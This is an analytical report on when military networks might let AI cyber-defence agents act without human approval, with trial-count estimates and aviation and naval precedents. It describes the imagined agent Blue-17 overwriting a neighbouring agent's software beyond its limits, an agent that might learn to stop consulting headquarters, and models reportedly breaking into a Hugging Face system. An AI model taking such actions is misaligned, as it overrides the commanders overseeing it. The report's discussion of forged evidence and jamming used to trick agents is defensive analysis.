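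A better detector would not remove his objection. In a hypothetical case, a known exploit is spreading through a particular network port. An agent at a headquarters correctly identifies it with 99% confidence and blocks the port on a central router, which stops the attack within seconds. But the agent has no information about who else depends on the port. A brigade's radios use it to report their positions, so the block also leaves the headquarters unable to track its troops.

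Stanton suggested that digital twins could help predict such effects. A twin would reveal this one only if it included the brigade's radios and their normal traffic, and field units move and reconnect constantly. The Army could also give agents a list of connections that they must not block without approval. The list would also need frequent updates, but updating it would be much easier than maintaining a copy of the whole network.

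He also asked whether the people who deploy an agent can code and understand network protocols. If they don't know what the agent is doing, he will not let it onto his network. Requiring them to understand why a language model chooses one action over another would exclude every agent built on one, because nobody fully understands that. It is achievable to require that they understand the actions the agent is permitted to take. An officer can know exactly what a ten-minute block on one address will do without knowing how the model chose the address. IRON's fixed set of functions would make this requirement easier to meet, whereas an agent free to rewrite any router's settings would not meet it.

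Stanton gives less weight to the harm from waiting. If malware is about to disable the same infantryman's radio, waiting for approval could also leave him without communications. The two generals may be closer in practice than they sound, since Eubank said in August that his command had not let any agent accept risk on its own. His task force is also sharing its tools with Stanton's command.

### Which US rules apply

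The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023. The directive covers weapon systems that can use lethal or non-lethal force by themselves. It does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", an exemption that DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) also noted. An agent that isolates computers or patches servers therefore does not need approval under the directive.

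The directive covers the development and testing of autonomous weapons, so a patch to such a weapon's targeting software could fall under it even though the agent that installs the patch does not. Either way, a commander would have good reason to keep such weapons off the list of machines an agent may patch.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which sets policy for AI in defence and intelligence and replaces a Biden administration memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from prioritising governance to prioritising fast adoption, with a series of deadlines for agencies to change how they buy, deploy and secure AI. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only lip service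 to constitutional rights.

The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's four themes (adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability) to become contract requirements. The firm also wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the Pentagon would soon update its policy on autonomous weapons, so the exemption for cyber tools could change.

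NSPM-11 also tells agencies to end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with administration policy. This affects remediation because a defending agent may depend on one company's model. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, although by April the White House was looking for ways to give agencies wider access to Anthropic's Mythos model. If the Army had to replace the model inside IRON at short notice, IRON's confidence thresholds would no longer be reliable, because a new model can be overconfident in different situations. The Army would have to require approval again until it had tested the replacement.

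The rule that most directly affects a defending agent is an older requirement that a senior official authorise a military IT system to operate before it goes into service. The owner documents the system and its protections, assessors check them, and the official accepts the remaining risk. The process is slow. The U.S. Army's *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* refers to thousands of control items in the Army's framework, and one team spent five months working out how they correspond to the 91 activities of the zero-trust programme.

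An agent complicates authorisation because it needs its own and also changes other systems after officials have approved them. Requiring a new decision after every blocked address or installed patch would defeat the purpose of automation. An official could instead approve a range of changes in advance, such as any signed patch from the software's maker, and continuous scanning could show whether the system had stayed within that range. To judge the risk, the official would still need to know the agent's error rate, which is the kind of evidence that Lexington's governance board needs.

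### NATO's design for platforms that are cut off

Operators cannot remotely supervise a vehicle that has lost its radio link. A NATO research group worked on this problem from 2016 to 2019 and published a general design, the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes a single vehicle, ship or drone with at least one computer that enemy malware has, or may have, infected. In this scenario, the enemy is jamming communications, or the crew is keeping radio silence to avoid detection. The crew has neither the time nor the skill to fight the malware, and a drone has no crew.

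The agent lives on the platform's computer and has five main functions:

- Sensing: it collects data and works out the state of the computer and its surroundings.
- Planning: it prepares possible responses and selects one.
- Action: it carries out the response, watches the effects and adjusts if necessary.
- Collaboration: it exchanges information with other agents and with headquarters when a link is available.
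- Learning: it uses its experience to improve later decisions.

The agent hides because malware may try to find and destroy it. It can delete or quarantine software, but only on its own computer and under rules of engagement. When a link exists, a remote controller can watch the agent, direct it or change its software.

Kott and colleagues accept that the agent may break the computer it is defending or destroy important data. They argue that a military has to weigh this risk against the death or destruction that the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. Stanton gives more weight to the risk of a mistaken action, but he is considering changes to a shared network, where one mistake could cut off many units. The NATO agent can damage only the computer it runs on, which makes its autonomy easier to accept, though the damage could still be serious if that computer is flying a drone.

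*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* describes such an agent, Blue-17, in a short imaginary battle. Blue-17 finds what looks like malware on its device and asks its command node for instructions. When it gets no reply, it asks two neighbouring agents, but neither replies in time. Because it is not certain that the program is malware, it moves the suspect program into a decoy environment to watch it instead of deleting it. One of the neighbours, Blue-23, then replies late with an invalid digital signature. Blue-17 concludes that Blue-23 has been compromised, quarantines it and overwrites it with a fresh copy of itself.

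The first decision is good because the decoy limits the harm if the alarm is false. The second is much riskier because an enemy could send a badly signed message in Blue-23's name to trick Blue-17 into disabling a healthy agent and erasing what it had learned. Overwriting software on another device would also break the NATO group's own limit on destructive actions. A safer agent would ignore the invalid message and look for other evidence before acting against a neighbour.

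Another weakness of the scenario is that the enemy decides when the agent is alone. If an agent gains more freedom when it loses contact with headquarters, an attacker can jam the radio and then feed it false evidence. The actions an agent may take alone should therefore be limited to those its owners would accept during jamming. The article also warns that an agent might learn from experience that asking headquarters is pointless and stop trying.

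Learning in the field fits poorly with the Army's current method. Lexington's staff correct an agent and check its work before they relax its limits, but an agent that retrains itself on a disconnected vehicle is no longer the version that anyone approved. In the article, agents upload their records when they return to a safer network, to help inform other agents. The Army could delay all learning until then and test the new version in a sandbox before sending it out. The agent would adapt more slowly to new malware, but this matters less for known threats.

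In 2019, Kott and colleagues knew of no agent with the abilities they described. Parts of the design are now practical, since language models small enough to run on a vehicle's computer can investigate alerts. No one has publicly tested the assumption that such an agent can win a long fight against adaptive malware without help.

### Work in Britain, Sweden and Canada

Other countries' published work is mostly research on narrower problems. Britain has gone furthest towards the NATO idea by testing agents on naval control equipment and a drone. Sweden's defence research agency has tested agents on its cyber range, and Canada's has helped test language models on training cases.

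To set their thresholds in IRON, the Army's administrators will need ratings of each type of machine like those the Swedish procurement agency drew up for the test. The units that depend on the machines are in the best position to supply the ratings.

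## How soon defence networks could drop human review

Defence networks will probably drop human review for one kind of action at a time, starting with the least dangerous, because a ten-minute block on an internet address can do far less harm than a faulty patch to a missile launcher. On US networks, agents could be making temporary blocks without review by 2028, but patches to weapon systems will probably still need human approval after 2032. Much of this gap comes from testing, since it takes far longer to show that an agent can safely take a rare, dangerous action than a common, harmless one.

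### Timetables for five actions

These dates are estimates of when some US defence networks could routinely allow each action without review. They are not official targets.

| Action | Plausible date | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Temporarily block an address or connection | 2027–2028 | Blocks expire automatically, with a cap on blocks per hour |
| Isolate an office computer | 2028–2029 | Several months of records show few wrong isolations |
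| Install a vendor's patch on office computers | 2028–2030 | Staged release and rollback work on military networks |
| Change network configuration | 2031–2032 for a few narrow changes, later for most | Networks become simpler and more alike |
| Patch a weapon system | After 2032 | Testers find a substitute for thousands of live trials |

Defence networks could drop human review of temporary blocks first, because most of the software already exists. The Department of Defense (2024) includes AI-enabled blocking in its zero trust plans. In an example from NSA, a central program detects unusual user behaviour and orders another program to end the connection, without a person approving the order. The Pentagon would still have to decide whether an AI agent may give such orders based on its own interpretation of the evidence.

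Microsoft already isolates some commercial customers' workstations automatically. Before a military network copies this, it needs its own records of which alerts were real, because the share of real alerts varies between networks. An agent that patches office computers adds little risk if it only schedules updates that the software's maker has signed. On classified networks, staff would still have to transfer each patch onto the network by an approved route, even if nobody reviewed the installation.

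Configuration changes are harder to automate because they can affect people the agent doesn't know about. Lieutenant General Stanton said in November that the Pentagon must automate these changes to keep pace with attackers, but cannot until its networks are less complex (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). Simplifying the networks after three decades of deferred maintenance will take years.

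Stanton also described a design that could let some units drop human review earlier. A corps commander could accept the risks of sharing data within their own part of the network, while a security device at the boundary protected SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information. The same boundary could confine an agent's mistakes to one unit, although that unit might be in combat.

### How many trials an agent needs

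The 3 ÷ n rule for error-free trials comes from a short calculation. If an agent's action fails with probability f and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3 ÷ n

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. At ten actions a day, that is 300 days. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4,740 trials, or 474 days.

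With invented but plausible figures, the five actions need very different amounts of time:

| Action | How often it occurs | Acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary block | 500 a day | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 days |
| Isolation of an office computer | 10 a day | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 days |
| New vendor patch | 5 a day | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 600 days |
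| Configuration change | 10 a day | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 years |
| Weapon-system patch | 1 a month | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 years |

The patch figure is the number of different patches, not the number of machines patched. Installing one patch on 10,000 identical laptops is closer to one trial than to 10,000, because a fault in the patch would probably affect them all. A six-day trial of temporary blocks would also be too short in practice, because it would miss month-end work and military exercises.

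An army cannot wait 2,500 years, so it would need other evidence before allowing weapons to be patched without review. Engineers could test each patch on spare hardware or prove that it cannot change certain functions. Both methods need people who know the weapon well, so there would be little reason not to have those people approve the patch.

These calculations assume that somebody notices every failure. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts missed about half of the agent's false positives. If reviewers on a defence network noticed only half of an agent's failures, they would need 6,000 apparently clean trials to support the same claim, which would take 600 days instead of 300.

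Replacing an agent's model may also restart the count of trials. If the Army did this every six months, the agent would complete only about 1,800 isolations with each model. Even if none failed, the Army could conclude only that the failure rate was below 1 in 600. The Army could keep an older model for longer, but it would give up improvements. A major change to the network raises the same problem, because the earlier trials took place under different conditions.

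### How much time simulation saves

Replaying old cases is the quickest way to test a new model. If staff have kept the evidence from 3,000 past alerts and know the right answers, they can run the new model on that evidence in less than 11 hours, assuming the 12.7 seconds per alert that the research system AIDA needed. The cases must be new to the model, or it may have already learned the answers. Replay cannot show what would have happened if the model had chosen a different action.

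A simulator or digital twin can show some of those consequences, but it saves less time than one might expect from the number of simulated runs. Suppose a simulator accurately reproduces 90% of the situations on a real network, and an agent makes almost no mistakes in a million simulated runs. To keep the overall failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the agent must fail less than once in 100 times in the other 10% of situations. Showing this takes 300 clean trials in those situations on the real network. An agent that acts ten times a day meets them about once a day, so the test still takes about 300 days.

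Testers could save time by deliberately staging the situations missing from the simulator. On a cyber range with real equipment, they could run ten such trials a day and finish in 30 days. They would have to know what the simulator leaves out, which is difficult. The Swedish researchers discovered several such gaps only when testing on their range.

For office networks, replay and staged trials could plausibly shorten a year of testing to two or three months. They would save much less time for a brigade's network in the field, because few test sites can reproduce moving vehicles, jammed radios and improvised connections.

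### The F-16 system that overrides its pilot

The US Air Force has already gone through a similar process with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which can take control of a fighter from its pilot. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the ground. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb and then returns control.

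Engineers began work on the system in 1984, according to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014). Air Force Magazine reports that the Air Force started fitting it to F-16s in September 2014. Technical problems account for only part of those 30 years. Until 1997 the system was mainly an aid to other flight tests, and when American money ran out in 1996, the team turned to Sweden for support. The programme gained momentum after 2003, when the defence secretary ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. The last big test programme began in 2008.

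Niedober and colleagues also describe a 2005–2006 study that found the rate of such crashes had not fallen, even though the military had added several ground-warning systems. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented pilot may react wrongly. This supports letting a system act without human review when a person has only seconds to respond.

Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that by autumn 2010 the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. Assuming independent trials, the formula above puts the failure rate below about 1 in 560. This bound is weaker than the 1 in 1,000 in the isolation example, but good enough for a system that acts only when a crash is otherwise likely.

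The test team also simulated every run before flying it and used flights to collect data where the simulation was poor, according to Skoog's *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*. Crews began with a margin of at least four seconds before the last possible moment to pull up, then reduced it in steps to 1.5 seconds. A cyber team could also proceed in steps, letting an agent isolate spare laptops first, then staff laptops, then servers.

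Pilots at first resisted automatic ground collision avoidance because they feared false alarms and did not want to give up control. The engineers therefore put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. They also measured when pilots would pull up on their own, so that the system would act only after that point. The first rescue came within weeks of installation and changed many minds, according to Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US government staff. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

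However, an intruder can forge evidence to trick a network defence agent into acting, a problem Auto GCAS does not face. Auto GCAS also needs only one kind of manoeuvre against one kind of danger, and engineers can calculate the last safe moment to pull up. A network defender usually cannot tell when an intruder is about to do serious damage, so an agent that waited until the last moment would often act too late.

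### Ship defences and automatic updates

The US Navy moved much faster with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship. The reference site NavWeaps dates the first prototype at sea to 1973 and the full trials to 1977. The first production guns went aboard the USS Coral Sea in 1980, seven years after the prototype. Phalanx can find a target, fire and check whether it has destroyed the target without human help, according to the Navy's *MK 15* (2021). The Navy needed the gun to work automatically because a crew has no time to decide when a missile is seconds from impact.

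Larger air-defence systems, Aegis and Patriot, have had automatic modes since the 1980s for raids too large for their operators to handle, though operators can override them. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) stresses that the US military has allowed autonomous weapons only in narrowly defined situations. The military developed and successfully tested LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that searched an area for missile launchers, but never put it into service. Leaders worried that it would hit the wrong target, especially during longer searches over larger areas.

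An incoming missile is easier to recognise than an intruder using an administrator's password. A missile-defence crew can also switch on an automatic mode for one raid, whereas a network agent works all day among people doing their jobs. But commanders could copy the temporary mode, letting agents isolate computers without review during a major cyberattack and requiring approval again afterwards. This could happen before any permanent change in policy, though an attacker might stage a small attack to trigger the looser rules.

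Automatic software updates are the closest precedent for autonomous patching. Google's Chrome browser has updated itself since its release in 2008. In 2015 Microsoft made most updates automatic on home editions of Windows 10, but it let businesses postpone them because a bad update could stop their work. In 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update did stop work at many businesses.

Software makers can watch the first machines to receive an update and stop the release if those machines fail. A classified network may not report failures to the maker, and a military may have only a few machines of a given type. The comparison between commercial and military networks therefore works well for office laptops, fairly well for ordinary servers and badly for weapons.

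### The 2023 roadmap and official targets

In June 2023, Lohn and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet put an autonomous cyber defence system into operation. Their roadmap recommended steps towards doing so. Governments and researchers have taken some of them:

| Recommended step | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Larger, more realistic simulations | Partial: Sweden's range test had 37 machines, still tiny beside a defence network |
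| Better places to test agents | Partial: Britain's programme paid for test environments |
| Sharing data on networks and attacks | Little visible progress: many studies still use training cases or small sets of recordings |
| Competitions with prizes | Done for finding and patching flaws, less so for responding to intrusions |
| Funding for five to ten years | Barely: British funding runs from 2022 to 2027, under separate contracts |
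| Limits on autonomy that match the risk | Partial: the US Army wants adjustable thresholds, but there seems to be no published standard with numbers |

The roadmap's caution about timing has held up, since people still oversaw all of the US Army's agents in October. However, Lohn and colleagues focused on reinforcement learning and finished their interviews in January 2023, just as language models were starting to improve quickly. With language models, agents can now investigate alerts without months of training in a simulator. Capability is therefore less of an obstacle than it was in 2023, and the lack of evidence that agents are reliable is a bigger one.

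No published survey seems to have asked specialists when defence networks will drop human review of agents' actions. The 23 experts interviewed for the roadmap discussed obstacles, and most of those consulted saw partial autonomy as a necessary step before full autonomy. *US cyber leaders look to AI to augment network activities* (Demarest, 2023) reports that in May 2023 Lieutenant General Barrett, then head of Army Cyber Command, compared automated networks to aircraft that fly and land on autopilot, and said they were "not scary". Airliners with autopilots still carry pilots, and Barrett gave no date for ending human review.

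The Pentagon's zero-trust deadlines are the nearest thing to an official timetable. Resnick (2025), in *Zero Trust Sprint Update*, gives these dates for unclassified and secret systems, with each US fiscal year ending on 30 September:

| Type of system | Basic "target" level | Advanced level |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IT | 2027 | 2032 |
| Operational technology, such as power and water controls | 2030, provisional | 2033, provisional |

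DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025) reported that deadlines for weapon systems were still in preparation. The zero trust target level for ordinary IT consists of 91 security outcomes, and the advanced level adds 61 more. Zero trust supplies the monitoring and enforcement programs that an agent needs, so a network that misses its deadline will probably be slower to use agents safely. However, none of these deadlines requires anyone to stop reviewing an agent's actions.

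### Pressure for faster change

Attackers have become much faster, so waiting for approval is riskier than it was when the roadmap appeared. OpenAI models reportedly broke into a data system at the AI company Hugging Face during recent testing, an incident Stanton described to Harper as "eye-opening". He argued that the same defences are needed whether or not anyone intended such an attack.

Defence organisations are also short of staff. The roadmap cited an estimate of 700,000 unfilled cybersecurity jobs across the United States in 2022. In *‘We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,’ Pentagon CIO says*, Graham (2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants to use technology to make better use of the skilled staff it has. However, people still have to test agents and set their limits. Stanton warned that even zero-trust equipment is hard to configure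 and that commands will fail to use it well without training. The shortage is therefore a good reason to automate routine blocks, but it could delay automating anything that needs careful testing.

Better models should also make fewer mistakes, and staff can use replay to confirm some improvements within a day. But fully verifying a model that is ten times as reliable takes ten times as many trials, so an agent may be reliable enough years before anyone can show that it is.

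### Reasons for delay

The most serious obstacle to dropping human review is the rare failure that does great harm, such as disconnecting troops under fire. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk because an ordinary week may contain no such failures. Old equipment makes these failures harder to predict and repair, and some of it cannot carry out or undo an agent's commands.

Shutting down operational technology to stop an attack can be as harmful as the attack. In a December 2025 conference speech reported by DefenseScoop, Resnick said switching off a system that controls water or power would amount to "a denial of service on yourself". An agent defending a base's power supply therefore needs a response that keeps the electricity on, such as blocking commands from the office network.

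Authorisation will slow the process less if officials approve a range of actions in advance. If every new model needs its own six-month approval, an agent could be out of date before it is allowed to act. Liability is a smaller obstacle. When an agent cuts off the wrong unit, the supplier may blame the administrator who set the threshold, and the administrator may blame the supplier's overconfident model. Lohn and colleagues expected complex disputes of this kind but saw no need for immediate regulation. These disputes are easier to address than missing test results because a contract can settle some of the questions in advance.

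### Signs that would change the estimates

Several developments over the next two years could move these dates:

| Development | Earlier dates if | Later dates if |
|---|---|---|
| The Army's IRON pilot | The Army reports few wrong actions among thousands on a live network | IRON still only recommends actions after the pilot |
| The 2027 zero-trust deadline | Most networks meet it | The Pentagon postpones it |
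| Replacement of an agent's model | The new model regains its permissions within days of passing replay tests | Every replacement brings months of human approval |
| Authorisation | Officials approve groups of reversible actions in advance | Officials require a decision for each change |
| A major incident | An intruder does serious damage while a correct response waits for approval | An agent cuts off a unit, or an attacker tricks it into doing so |

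The wrong-action rate from a live network would be the most useful of these, because no armed force seems to have published one. If the Army reported 3,000 isolations of office computers with no serious mistakes, and reviewers had checked them carefully, it could reasonably begin isolating office computers without review in 2027. The same result would not justify letting an agent change a router that field units depend on.

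A single incident could still outweigh these statistics. The first F-16 rescue won over many pilots, even though one more success barely changed the test record. If an agent cut off soldiers' network access in combat, commanders might withdraw permission even for temporary blocks on office networks.
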